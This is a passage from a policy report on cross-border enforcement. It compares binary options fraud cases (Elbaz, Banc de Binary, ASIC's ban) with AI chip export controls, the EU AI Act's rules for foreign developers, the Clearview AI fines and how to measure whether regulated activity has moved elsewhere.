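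The case of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, may be much larger. US officials are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which it denies. The Information has linked more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that Nvidia learned at some point that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Huang had known about the government's investigation since 2024, but Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list until June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

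Huang also publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, which Nvidia had long denied. He said that the company followed export rules but could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain, and that it was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press. The inquiry continues, and the committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

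The admission is good evidence that chips were diverted, because it was against Nvidia's interest, but it doesn't show how many. The research firm SemiAnalysis has put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

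This is one firm's estimate, and the known cases account for only part of it. Even $7 billion would buy only about 200,000 chips at $35,000 each. If the total is roughly right, batches that looked small to enforcers added up to enough chips for several very large data centres. The controls still made chips more expensive and riskier to get, and nobody knows how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought if the sales had been legal.

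### What the rental rule has done so far

It is too early to judge the effects of the November rule, but companies have begun to react. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, usually goes about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but may now have to wait until early 2027 or later.

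Both reports rely on anonymous sources and describe what companies expect. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, but BIS can still grant licences. Z.AI was already behind schedule before the rule could have had much effect, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation of their models. Z.AI has since released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says it performs as well as models three or four times that size. If that is true, better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

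The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, or 7%, and Asian data centres began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. These figures suggest that the rule has affected legal rentals, although one month's price change could have other causes. They do not show whether the Chinese customers have gone without computing power or found it elsewhere.

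### Customer checks by cloud providers

A provider can ask its customers who they are, who owns them and what they want the computing power for. Banks must make the same kind of checks, called "know your customer", to prevent money laundering. *Beyond Training* credits Egan and Heim with proposing that the US government require these checks of companies that supply computing power for advanced AI. A provider can also see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, without looking at the customer's data.

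American rules now require such checks in certain situations. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing each application to sell H200s and weaker chips to China, instead of presuming that it would refuse a licence. In return, applicants must list intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and describe how the recipient will prevent unauthorised remote access, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) adds that the ordinary bans on military uses and users still apply to those chips. The November rule extends customer checks to data centres in other countries.

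Under the 2025 rule, a cloud provider risked helping to break the law if a customer trained a controlled model and sent the weights abroad. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers facing this risk to ask customers about their plans. BIS has since abolished the export category for model weights, so the risk has probably gone and providers have less reason to ask.

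Customers can evade a provider's checks by hiding their ownership behind layers of companies. The provider may not discover that a new Singapore company with local directors has Chinese owners unless it traces the ownership through several countries. Binary options regulators had the same trouble with companies in Anguilla and the Marshall Islands, even though they had legal powers to demand documents. The provider also earns money from every customer it accepts, which gives it a reason not to look closely. If the data centre operator is part of the scheme, its checks are worthless, so the chip seller has to check the operator.

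Because the threshold applies to one data centre or a linked group, a customer could also avoid it by renting smaller amounts from several unrelated providers, none of which would see the total. That is a poor way to train a large model, which needs chips that exchange data constantly, but it could work well for other tasks. A regulator could see the total only if providers also reported smaller customers.

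### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a chip seller or a government check whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. In the usual design, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time sets an upper limit on how far the chip is from the server.

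If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels only 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network congestion can delay a reply even from a chip that has never moved.

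Location checks have a weaker legal basis than customer checks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes plans for location checks, and Nvidia has built the technology, according to Redwood Research. But the plan does not bind chip buyers, and the main provisions of the November rule rely on licences and customer checks instead.

Location checks would probably have helped in a case like Megaspeed's, where the seller had trouble finding out what was in the customer's data centres. A chip that stopped responding would have been an early warning, but someone would still have had to act on it, for example by refusing further sales until an inspector had seen the chip. The checks can't help with chips that lack the feature and whose owners don't want to install it. They also don't prevent evasion through renting, since a chip in Johor reports the same location whoever is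 using it.

### How chip suppliers compare with card networks

When Mastercard and Visa blocked binary options payments from Canada, they stopped sellers that no regulator had yet found. Chip suppliers look similar to these card networks, because a few companies supply the chips that every large developer needs.

The comparison with card networks works better for renting chips than for buying them. A card network handles every payment, so it can cut off a seller at any time, and a cloud provider can likewise end a customer's access within minutes. But a chip that goes to China after it is sold can run there for years without the maker's help, unless the maker has built in a way to check or disable it. Until November 2026, US law controlled purchases but not rentals, even though a supplier can reverse a rental much more easily.

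There are also far more data centres than card networks. Two networks could cover most online card payments in Canada with one policy each. Data centre operators work in dozens of countries and compete for the same customers, so an operator that refuses a suspicious client may lose the business to a less careful one.

Card networks also had their own reasons to drop binary options sellers, whereas chip and cloud companies have a reason to keep Chinese AI developers, which are large customers that pay their bills. If SemiAnalysis is right, refusing such customers has already cost or delayed billions of dollars in business. Chip and cloud companies therefore need the threat of losing their American supplies to make them refuse, and only the US government can make that threat.

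Chips are harder to replace than card payments. A binary options customer whose card was blocked could send a wire transfer instead, but a developer that loses access to Nvidia chips has to find other chips, adapt its software to them and probably accept slower progress. A partial block on chips may therefore achieve more than a partial block on cards did.

### What chip controls cannot reach

Chip rules cannot stop someone from using model weights they have already copied if they have enough computing power to run them. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and *Beyond Training* notes that developers can now compress capable models to fit on consumer hardware. The paper also cites an argument that very efficient open-weight models make controls on large computing providers partly obsolete.

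US officials can also do little about chips already in China except wait for them to wear out or become obsolete, unless the chips need parts or software from American suppliers. Chinese companies can also buy chips made at home. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes these domestic chips as still maturing and puts the possible delay to Chinese models at up to nine months. The November rule is also meant to slow China's chip development, by making it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers in restricted countries. But a control that makes foreign chips scarce also gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to pay for domestic ones.

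The location of inference, meaning the use of a trained model to answer questions or do work, may change most quickly. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad. Training needs many chips in constant contact, but different users' questions can be processed separately, so a company can spread inference over small sites in several countries. The November rule covers inference as well as training, but a small site may stay below its threshold. An independent company in another country that downloads an open-weight model and serves its own customers may fall outside the rule altogether.

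Moving inference abroad could also help a developer stay below a training threshold. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. A developer could then do a hundredth of the training and compensate by using more computing power in another country to run the model.

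Customer checks are also harder at this stage. A training customer is usually one large client with a long contract, while an inference service may receive huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. Inspecting those requests would reveal far more about private users than recording who rented a cluster.

The paper examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them. That finding assumes the company running the model cooperates, and the paper rates none of the 20 as adequate against a technically strong government that runs its own models. One researcher made the ratings, and a second person checked seven of them.

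### Export controls as evidence for safety rules

The US government wrote these controls to protect national security, so they depend on who is using the chips. A French or American developer can rent 100,000 of them without showing that its model is safe, while a Chinese university with a harmless project may need a licence. A safety rule would have to treat all three according to what they were building. It would have to require providers to report any customer that used enough computing power to build a dangerous model, including their largest and most profitable American clients.

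The controls also have more political support than a safety rule is likely to get. In early 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill on remote access, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, and senators from both parties attacked Huang over smuggling. Even so, within about a year the government dropped its worldwide rule after protests, suspended the 50% rule during trade talks and relaxed its policy on H200s. A company might reasonably wait before investing heavily in avoiding such a rule.

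Smaller countries can copy very little of this. Britain or Brazil could require data centres on its territory to check their customers, but neither could stop TSMC from supplying a developer elsewhere. For that they would need American help, which the United States would be most likely to give when the developer was Chinese.

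## Pursuing companies and people across borders

Blocking a seller's payments or refusing to sell it chips interrupts its business but does not make anyone repay customers or go to prison. To do that, an enforcer has to show that its law covers the conduct, identify who controls the business, get evidence from abroad, win a judgment and collect on it. Enforcers had trouble with every step in binary options cases, and collecting was usually the hardest.

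### Lee Elbaz and three messages to Maryland

Lee Elbaz ran Yukom, the Israeli company that handled customers for the BinaryBook and BigOption brands. Agents at a related company first persuaded customers to deposit at least $250. Yukom's "retention" staff then pressed them for more money and stopped them from withdrawing it. The staff used false names and lied about their qualifications, their location and how they were paid. Customers around the world deposited more than $100 million, including millions from Americans.

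The FBI arrested Elbaz in September 2017, when she arrived in New York on holiday. In March 2018 a grand jury charged her with conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud, the US crime of using phone or internet messages to commit fraud. A jury convicted her on all four counts on 7 August 2019. The judge sentenced her to 22 years in prison in December 2019 and ordered her to pay $28 million in restitution in August 2020, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Lee Elbaz*.

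Each wire fraud count concerned one message to a customer in Maryland: an email with bank transfer instructions, a phone call, and an email asking for a completed deposit form. Elbaz appealed, arguing that the wire fraud law did not apply to a scheme run from Israel.

The appeal court's 2022 ruling, in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Lee Elbaz*, considered the question in two stages. American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The court held that the wire fraud law's mention of "foreign commerce" was not a clear enough indication, so Elbaz won the first stage.

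The second stage depended on the law's "focus", meaning the conduct it mainly regulates, and on where that conduct took place. The court decided that the focus was the use of the wire, partly because each message counts as a separate offence and prosecutors can bring a case wherever a message was sent or received. The three customers had received their messages in Maryland, so these were domestic crimes. If the focus had been the fraudulent scheme, the crime would have happened in Israel, where Elbaz had worked.

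The court cancelled the $28 million restitution order for the same reason and sent it back for recalculation. An agreement in Israel to cheat a German by telephone is not wire fraud under US law, so customers with no connection to a crime in the United States could not receive restitution. The court left the prison sentence alone because the trial judge had said it would have been the same in any case. On 10 October 2023, the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Elbaz v. United States*. The Justice Department has not announced a new total for Elbaz on its case page, but in September 2025 a judge ordered a co-defendant, Yakov Cohen, to pay $7 million jointly with her.

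Other American courts might have been harder to persuade. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Will the Supreme Court Resolve the Circuit Split on the Geographic Scope* explains that the federal appeal court in New York requires the use of American wires to be a "core component" of the scheme. The court in Elbaz's case did not apply that test. A call centre that phones Americans every day would probably meet either court's test, but a foreign company that sent one stray email might not.

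A foreign AI developer with American users sends far more than three messages to the United States, but wire fraud also requires a fraud. Failing to file a safety report is not fraud, though lying to American investors or customers about safety test results might be. For other violations, an AI law has to establish its own connection to foreign companies.

### Names, records and witnesses

After a lawsuit lasting three and a half years, the CFTC could still say only that Jonathan Cartu and two other defendants were "believed to be residents of Israel" (*Federal Court Orders Binary Options Firm and Owners to Pay*, 2024). Offshore registers were little help in finding such people, and the sales staff used false names.

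A whistleblower inside the business gave information that helped American prosecutors convict Elbaz, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Binary options queen Lee Elbaz jailed for 22 years* (2019). In January 2018, Israeli police and the FBI searched the office of SpotOption, the software supplier, for evidence in the same case. Its records were a good place to look because it had access to its brands' customer databases.

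Securities regulators can also request evidence from each other under IOSCO's 2002 Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding, which more than 120 authorities have signed. A signatory can ask another for bank and trading records, the names of a company's real owners, and statements from people who may have relevant information. The other signatory may not refuse merely because the conduct is legal in its own country. This is probably the agreement's most useful clause against businesses that exploit differences between countries' laws.

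The agreement still has large gaps. It is not a binding treaty, and a regulator can refuse a request that conflicts with its own law or its country's essential interests. It covers only authorities that have signed it. It also provides only for sharing information, so regulators cannot use it to arrest a manager, make a foreign bank hand over money, or enforce an American judgment in Israel. A stronger version from 2017 adds telephone and internet records, compelled testimony and help with freezing assets, but fewer regulators have joined it.

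In the Banc de Binary case, the CFTC thanked regulators in Cyprus, Israel, Ontario, Switzerland and Britain, so regulators did cooperate across borders. It is harder for countries to share witnesses than documents. Elbaz wanted four Israelis to testify in her defence, but all four declined after prosecutors warned them that three of them were under indictment. The appeal court found nothing improper in the warning. The refusals hurt the defence in this case, but a prosecutor would have the same problem with a foreign witness who feared arrest.

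### Winning in court against an empty chair

| US case | Filed | Result | Sums ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banc de Binary | June 2013 | Settlement, March 2016 | $7.1 million for customers; $3.95 million in penalties |
| Vault Options and Global Trader 365 | February 2016 | Default judgment, July 2016 | $1.6 million in restitution; $3 million penalty |
| Yukom group | August 2019 | Default judgment against eight defendants, January 2025 | $112.9 million in restitution; $338.7 million penalty |
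| Cartu group | September 2020 | Default judgment, March 2024 | More than $204 million in total |

Banc de Binary is the only group in the table that settled with the regulators. The SEC and the CFTC both sued it in June 2013 for selling binary options illegally to Americans. Under the settlement, the group and its founder, Oren Laurent, agreed to give up $7.1 million in proceeds. They also agreed to pay penalties of $1.95 million to the SEC and $2 million to the CFTC, according to the SEC's *Banc de Binary Ltd., et al* (2016). The total was about $11 million, because the $7.1 million that both agencies announced was a single payment settling both cases. The court approved a list of the American customers who were owed money, according to the CFTC's *Banc de Binary Litigation*, and the National Futures Association, an industry body, handled the refunds.

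The group had a reason to settle because it still had a business to protect. It held a Cypriot licence, which had already led to a much smaller settlement there, and it depended on banks and a recognisable name.

The Yukom defendants had less to protect. The CFTC sued nine companies and people and served all of them, but only Cohen appeared in court, according to FX News Group's *Yakov Cohen agrees to pay disgorgement of $7M to settle CFTC charges*. Cohen agreed in September 2024 to give up $7 million. In January 2025 the court ordered the other eight, including Elbaz, to pay more than $451 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders International Enterprise To Pay Over $451 Million*. That total consisted of restitution and a penalty exactly three times as large. The order came more than ten years after the fraud began in 2014, and most of the companies it named were registered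 on small islands.

A regulator can win a default judgment quickly. The CFTC got one against two Israeli firms, Vault Options and Global Trader 365, in less than six months, according to LeapRate. But a defendant that ignores the court probably won't pay. The regulator then has to find assets in the United States or seek help from a foreign court, which may be reluctant to enforce a penalty if nobody presented a defence.

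ASIC obtained Australian court orders against operators in the Seychelles, the Marshall Islands and the UK. Such orders are useful if an operator has staff, a bank account or customers' money in Australia. An Australian court has no direct control over anything held in the Seychelles, so ASIC would need help from the authorities there.

In 2021, the SEC took a different approach and sued SpotOption, which supplied the brands' software. The alleged fraud had cost Americans more than $100 million through those brands, and one case against the supplier could cover many of them without a separate lawsuit against each offshore company. But customers' contracts were with the brands, so the SEC had to show that SpotOption took part in the fraud, for example by adjusting customers' chances of winning. The SEC also sued more than three years after SpotOption had closed its binary options platform,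 so the case could punish the company but came far too late to protect the platform's customers.

AI regulators may have a similar choice between pursuing many small deployers and pursuing the company that supplies their model. The case against the supplier is strongest if it runs the model itself and can see what its customers are doing. If it has only published the weights, it has no customer database and no settings to adjust, so much less of the SEC's argument would apply.

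### Money recovered and money lost

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports an estimate that binary options fraud took $5 billion to $10 billion a year at its height. The orders in the four cases in the table total about $670 million. Even if paid in full, they would equal only 7% to 13% of one year's takings at that level. At least half of the total is penalties, which normally go to the government.

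If SpotOption supplied half of a market worth $5 billion, its 2016 revenue was only about 2% of what the brands it supplied took in, far below its top rate. The $5 billion estimate may well be too high, or the industry may have been past its peak by 2016. Either way, customers probably got back a small fraction of their losses.

Individual cases give firmer ratios, and they vary widely:

- Regulators put American customers' net deposits with Banc de Binary at about $11 million. The settlement set aside roughly $9 million for them, or 82%.
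- The SEC settled a $5 million fraud case against two Israelis for $1.2 million, or 24%, as The Times of Israel reported.
- In the Yukom case, Nikolova, in *Court orders binary options fraudster Lee Elbaz to pay $28m in restitution*, put the estimated loss at more than $106 million. Cohen's $7 million is less than 7% of that.

These are sums that courts ordered or defendants agreed to pay, so customers may have received less. When the CFTC announced the Banc de Binary settlement, it warned that wrongdoers may not have enough money to pay restitution. Banc de Binary's foreign customers, probably the majority, got nothing from the American settlement.

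Refunds also attracted impostors, who claimed to work for the SEC and demanded a fee from Banc de Binary's customers to release their money. The Justice Department has warned Yukom's victims about similar calls. An agency that announces a compensation fund should say in the same announcement that customers never have to pay to claim.

### Whether prison deterred more than fines

Personal liability is attractive against businesses that own very little, because a company can dissolve and leave a fine unpaid, but a manager cannot transfer a prison sentence to a company in an offshore jurisdiction such as Anguilla.

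American courts have sentenced at least 14 other people from the Yukom operation, according to the case page for Elbaz and the Justice Department's page for *United States v. Yakov Cohen, et al*. Most received between four months and three years in prison. Elbaz's 22 years was more than seven times the longest of these terms. She had been chief executive and went to trial, while many of the others pleaded guilty. Charges against one defendant were dismissed in April 2026, and the department lists no outcome for three others. One of the three is Yosef Herzog, who also did not appear in the CFTC's case against him.

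The Times of Israel argued that American cases made more of an impression in Israel when the sums were larger or the sentences longer. Almost every major Israeli news outlet reported Elbaz's sentence. The newspaper also suggested that publicity from the $11 million settlement may have led Banc de Binary to close less than a year later, even though nobody had gone to prison. The company blamed bad press, while some people in the industry suspected that it was changing its name rather than closing.

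Elbaz's sentence cannot explain why the Israeli firms closed, because she received it in December 2019, almost two years after Israel's ban on foreign sales took effect. Her arrest in 2017 could have frightened some managers. But others had already begun moving work to countries such as Romania, and the easiest precaution after her arrest was to avoid travelling to the United States. Personal liability probably deterred people with family, property or customers there, though nobody has measured how many.

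The binary options trade has not ended. In September 2026 the Israel Securities Authority sent prosecutors a file on Pocket Option, an unlicensed platform suspected of soliciting Israelis through social media, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Управление ценных бумаг передало в госпрокуратуру дело о незаконной торговле бинарными опционами* (2026). Israel, once the home of the industry, now has to deal with platforms that solicit its own residents from abroad.

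Executives of frontier AI developers are much easier to find than binary options managers. They use their own names, speak at conferences and travel often, so the threat of arrest would matter to them. But most duties in AI law are civil, and extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so governments are unlikely to extradite a chief executive over a late incident report.

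A narrower offence would be more practical. Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator require a company to name a senior manager, who can be prosecuted for failing to prevent certain offences in the company's answers to the regulator, such as giving false information. An AI law could do the same for lies about safety tests. Other countries would be more likely to help, because deceiving an official investigation is a crime in many of them. The threat of prosecution would also fall on someone who could correct the answer.

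### The EU's representative for foreign developers

The EU AI Act tries to give regulators someone within reach before anything goes wrong. Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, in writing, before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

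The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documents for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It can also receive official letters on the developer's behalf. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

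This would have solved some of the problems in the binary options cases, because an investigator would have had an address, a contact and a set of records without writing to Anguilla. But the representative is mainly a way to reach the developer, and the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer. A developer could hire as its representative a small firm with few assets, from which the Commission could not collect a large fine.

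Other EU laws go further. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows authorities to hold a foreign platform's legal representative liable for the platform's breaches. The EU's rules on medical devices can make a representative liable for a foreign manufacturer's defective products. Similar liability for AI would give representatives a reason to demand insurance or a deposit before accepting a client. Representatives would also charge more, which might lead a small developer to stop offering its model in Europe.

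The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require access to the model through an online interface or source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

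Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could still be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The provision refers to the provider's turnover and, unlike California's SB 53, does not mention affiliates. A group that had put its model in a low-revenue subsidiary could therefore argue for a lower maximum fine.

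Regulators should be able to collect a fine from a developer with European offices, customers and bank accounts. If a developer has none of these, an order to restrict the model may be more useful, because app stores and cloud providers in Europe can act on it.

### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet without asking the people in them. Its software lets police forces and other customers identify a person by comparing a new photograph with that collection. European data protection law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Europe, so several regulators decided they could fine Clearview even though it had no office there.

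| Country | Action against Clearview |
|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million fine, 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million fine, 2022 |
| France | €20 million fine, 2022; another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine, 2024, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |
| Britain | £7.5 million fine, 2022, which Clearview appealed |

The fines in the four EU countries total €95.7 million, before any extra Dutch penalties. Clearview responded to the Dutch decision by saying that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. It was largely right about enforcement in practice, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines. Italy had also ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company that ignores a €20 million fine has little reason to obey that order.

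Clearview did contest the British fine, and the dispute was about jurisdiction. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, whose activities it considered outside the scope of the data protection law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that decision, ruling that the regulator did have jurisdiction, and sent the rest of Clearview's appeal back to the first tribunal. More than three years after the fine, it was still undecided whether Clearview had broken the law.

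Regulators had more success with users in their own countries. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations using the service could expect heavy fines. Penalising users can take away a foreign company's local market, but it doesn't make the company delete the photographs it has already collected.

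American plaintiffs also did better, because Clearview could not ignore an American court. In a 2022 settlement in Illinois, it agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a judge approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million, because Clearview did not have enough cash to pay them. That implies the company was worth about $225 million. The European fines came to nearly half of this, so Clearview might have struggled to pay them even if it had wanted to.

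Enforcers have begun to look at the people who run a company as well as the company itself. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, it said it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, saying that the EU authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions. A criminal case could make it risky for the managers to visit Europe, just as visiting New York proved risky for Elbaz.

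The Clearview case is a good guide only to small AI companies that can do without Europe. The largest developers earn too much there to abandon the market over a fine. OpenAI and DeepSeek both changed their services after Italian regulators intervened. An AI company that trains on Europeans' data but sells only elsewhere would be more like Clearview, and European regulators should expect similar trouble collecting fines from it.

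### What AI authorities can share

AI authorities have no public agreement like IOSCO's. Inside the EU, the AI Office and national regulators must cooperate, and the AI Act lets them exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. But this does not oblige a regulator in California or Japan to collect documents for the EU.

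California's SB 53 is narrower. It lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It does not list foreign regulators, so a report about a model used worldwide might stay in the United States unless the federal government passed it on.

Government AI institutes, including those of Britain, the United States and Japan, formed an international network in November 2024. They compare methods and have tested models together. This scientific cooperation helps them agree on what a dangerous capability looks like, but the institutes mostly depend on developers' consent to see a model, and they cannot give a foreign regulator records that they have no power to demand.

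Data protection authorities are further ahead. The British and Australian regulators investigated Clearview together from 2020, under an existing arrangement for cross-border privacy cases. In 2021 the Australian regulator ordered the company to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement for cases involving personal data, but not for those about biological weapons or a model's behaviour in safety tests.

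An AI version of the IOSCO agreement would have to list training compute, internal safety tests, incident reports, cloud contracts and the real owners of each company among the records it covers. It should also copy the rule that a regulator may not refuse a request for help just because the conduct is legal at home, since AI laws differ even more than securities laws did. Developers would object that their test results contain trade secrets, and governments would hesitate to send details of a dangerous capability abroad. Regulators could start with ownership and incident records, which are less sensitive, and arrange to inspect the rest in the developer's country.

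## Measuring whether a rule stops an activity or only moves it

Sharing records across borders would also help regulators find out whether a rule has worked. Licensed firms must report their clients, trades and losses to their regulator, but offshore firms report nothing. If a customer closes an account in Sydney and opens one with a company in Vanuatu, the Australian figures improve as much as if the customer had stopped betting. Displacement, where a rule moves activity elsewhere instead of ending it, therefore looks like success in the data regulators usually have.

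### What ASIC's finding covered

When ASIC extended its binary options ban in 2022, it called the ban "fully effective in preventing retail clients from losing money" on the product in Australia. In the 13 months before the ban, losing accounts lost A$15.7 million and winning accounts gained A$1.7 million, for a net loss of A$14 million, which fell to zero after the ban.

The figures came from five licensed issuers and covered the 13 months before the ban and the eight months after it, according to a letter from ASIC (2022) to the government office that reviews new regulation. ASIC had worded the finding more carefully that May, when it said that retail clients had made no losses, or profits, "with licensed issuers" since the ban began, and that this was "as expected". A licensed firm that obeyed the ban had no retail binary options clients, so it could not have any losses by such clients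 to report.

The finding is good evidence that the licensed firms complied. It excludes trading with unlicensed offshore firms, because the five issuers had no records of it. The letter also certified that the ban was working, so ASIC did not have to prepare a new impact statement before extending it.

ASIC had considered displacement before the ban but had not estimated its size. ASIC's *Product intervention* (2021), the impact statement for the original ban, estimated that it would cost firms about A$67,000 a year and save Australian clients at least A$6.7 million a year. The A$6.7 million was ASIC's estimate of Australians' total losses with licensed firms, so in this calculation ASIC assumed that none of these clients would lose money elsewhere instead.

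Three respondents to ASIC's consultation warned that clients would go to unregulated offshore providers. ASIC agreed that this was dangerous and admitted that its public warnings might not stop people. It promised to watch for unlicensed sellers and pointed out that Parliament had recently increased the penalties.

One respondent proposed that ASIC keep binary options legal but require risk warnings, published pricing methods and a test of each client's knowledge, and ban sign-up bonuses. Clients would then have less reason to go offshore. ASIC rejected this because the product would still have a negative expected return, and compliance would cost about A$1.1 million a year. This was reasonable on the evidence it had, since keeping clients' trading in Australia helps them only if they lose less there than offshore.

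ASIC also planned to watch whether firms got around the ban within Australia by inventing new products with similar risks or by reclassifying retail clients as wholesale clients, whom the ban did not protect. Reclassified clients would probably have kept losing money, because 68% of wholesale clients lost money on binary options in the months after the ban.

The European evidence that ASIC relied on has the same weakness. ASIC cited a review by ESMA (2020) as showing that the European bans had been effective. ESMA found that the EU no longer had an authorised retail market in binary options and that national regulators had reported few breaches. Both findings would be true if authorised firms obeyed the ban, wherever their customers went. ESMA did check one way around the ban, which was for clients to be treated as professionals. The number of binary options clients in that category had risen,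 but it was small compared with the number of retail clients before the ban.

A survey of the licensed firms' former clients could have filled some of the gap. The firms knew who these clients were and had to notify them of the ban. A random sample of 400 would have given the share who had moved offshore to within about five percentage points, if everyone answered honestly. Some would not have, since people who have lost money to an illegal website may be embarrassed to say so.

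### A simple test

A ban can reduce total harm even if some of the activity moves elsewhere. Suppose a share *d* of the activity moves, the rest stops, and each unit that moves does *m* times as much harm as before. Total harm is then *d* × *m* times its old level, so the ban reduces harm if *d* × *m* is below 1. If 20% moves and becomes three times as harmful, *d* × *m* is 0.6 and harm falls by 40%.

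For binary options, *m* could be very large. The net loss of A$14 million in 13 months is about A$12.9 million a year, or roughly A$1,080 for each of the roughly 12,000 retail clients. The average loss to binary options scams in 2017 was A$43,000, according to figures from Australia's consumer protection agency that ASIC quotes. Someone who went from a licensed firm to a scam could lose about 40 times as much. At that ratio, the ban would do more harm than good if more than about 2.5% of clients, or 300 people, did so.

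That is close to a worst case, because people who lose a lot are more likely to report it, some offshore firms do pay their winners, and some of those 300 people might have fallen for a scam anyway. ASIC also expected publicity about the ban to make such scams less successful. But a regulator can't dismiss displacement just because few customers move.

The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. Australia's rules for impact statements generally exclude effects on foreign consumers, so the official calculation would not have changed if the ban had led a provider to move abroad and sell to foreigners from there.

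### European claims about CFDs

The best-known claims of displacement in Europe concern CFDs. These claims are only indirect evidence about binary options, because a CFD client could stay with a licensed broker and trade with less leverage.

After the limits began in August 2018, national regulators reported fewer retail CFD accounts, less trading and less client money than a year earlier. Clients may have stopped, traded less or gone abroad, and the figures don't show how many did each. When ESMA asked for evidence in September 2019, it received ten responses, eight of them from the industry. Several respondents said retail clients were trading more with unregulated or non-EU providers. Some also reported clients switching to other leveraged products.

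The head of compliance at the broker Hantec Markets said in Euromoney's *Europe's retail FX CFD ban 'ineffective' before being scrapped* that the aim of protecting retail clients had "completely failed". Traders were getting the old leverage from offshore brokers, without EU protections. According to the article, nobody can know how many had moved, because offshore brokers do not report their client numbers or trading volumes.

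The claim of complete failure is hard to reconcile with the one solid figure on lost clients. XTB, a large Polish broker, lost a little over 15% of its active clients immediately after the limits began. Euromoney also cites an American study that found that leverage caps cut the losses of highly leveraged currency traders by 40%. If XTB was typical, all the clients it lost went offshore, and the Europeans who stayed benefited as much as those traders, total harm as a share of its earlier level would be 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15*m*, or 0.51 + 0.15*m*. Here *m* is the losses of those who moved, as a multiple of their earlier losses. The limits would have reduced harm unless those who moved lost more than 3.3 times as much as before.

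This calculation may make the limits look more effective than they were. A Polish brokers' association said that the more active investors were the ones leaving, so 15% of clients could account for much more than 15% of the trading. A client might also keep an account at home and open another abroad. On the other hand, some of XTB's missing clients had probably stopped trading.

Better results among the remaining clients don't prove that a rule worked either, because results can improve when losing clients move offshore. Finance Magnates reported that the average profitability of Polish retail investors rose noticeably after the limits. But if 80 of a broker's 100 clients lose money and 20 of the losers move offshore, the share of losing clients falls from 80% to 75%, even though nobody is doing better.

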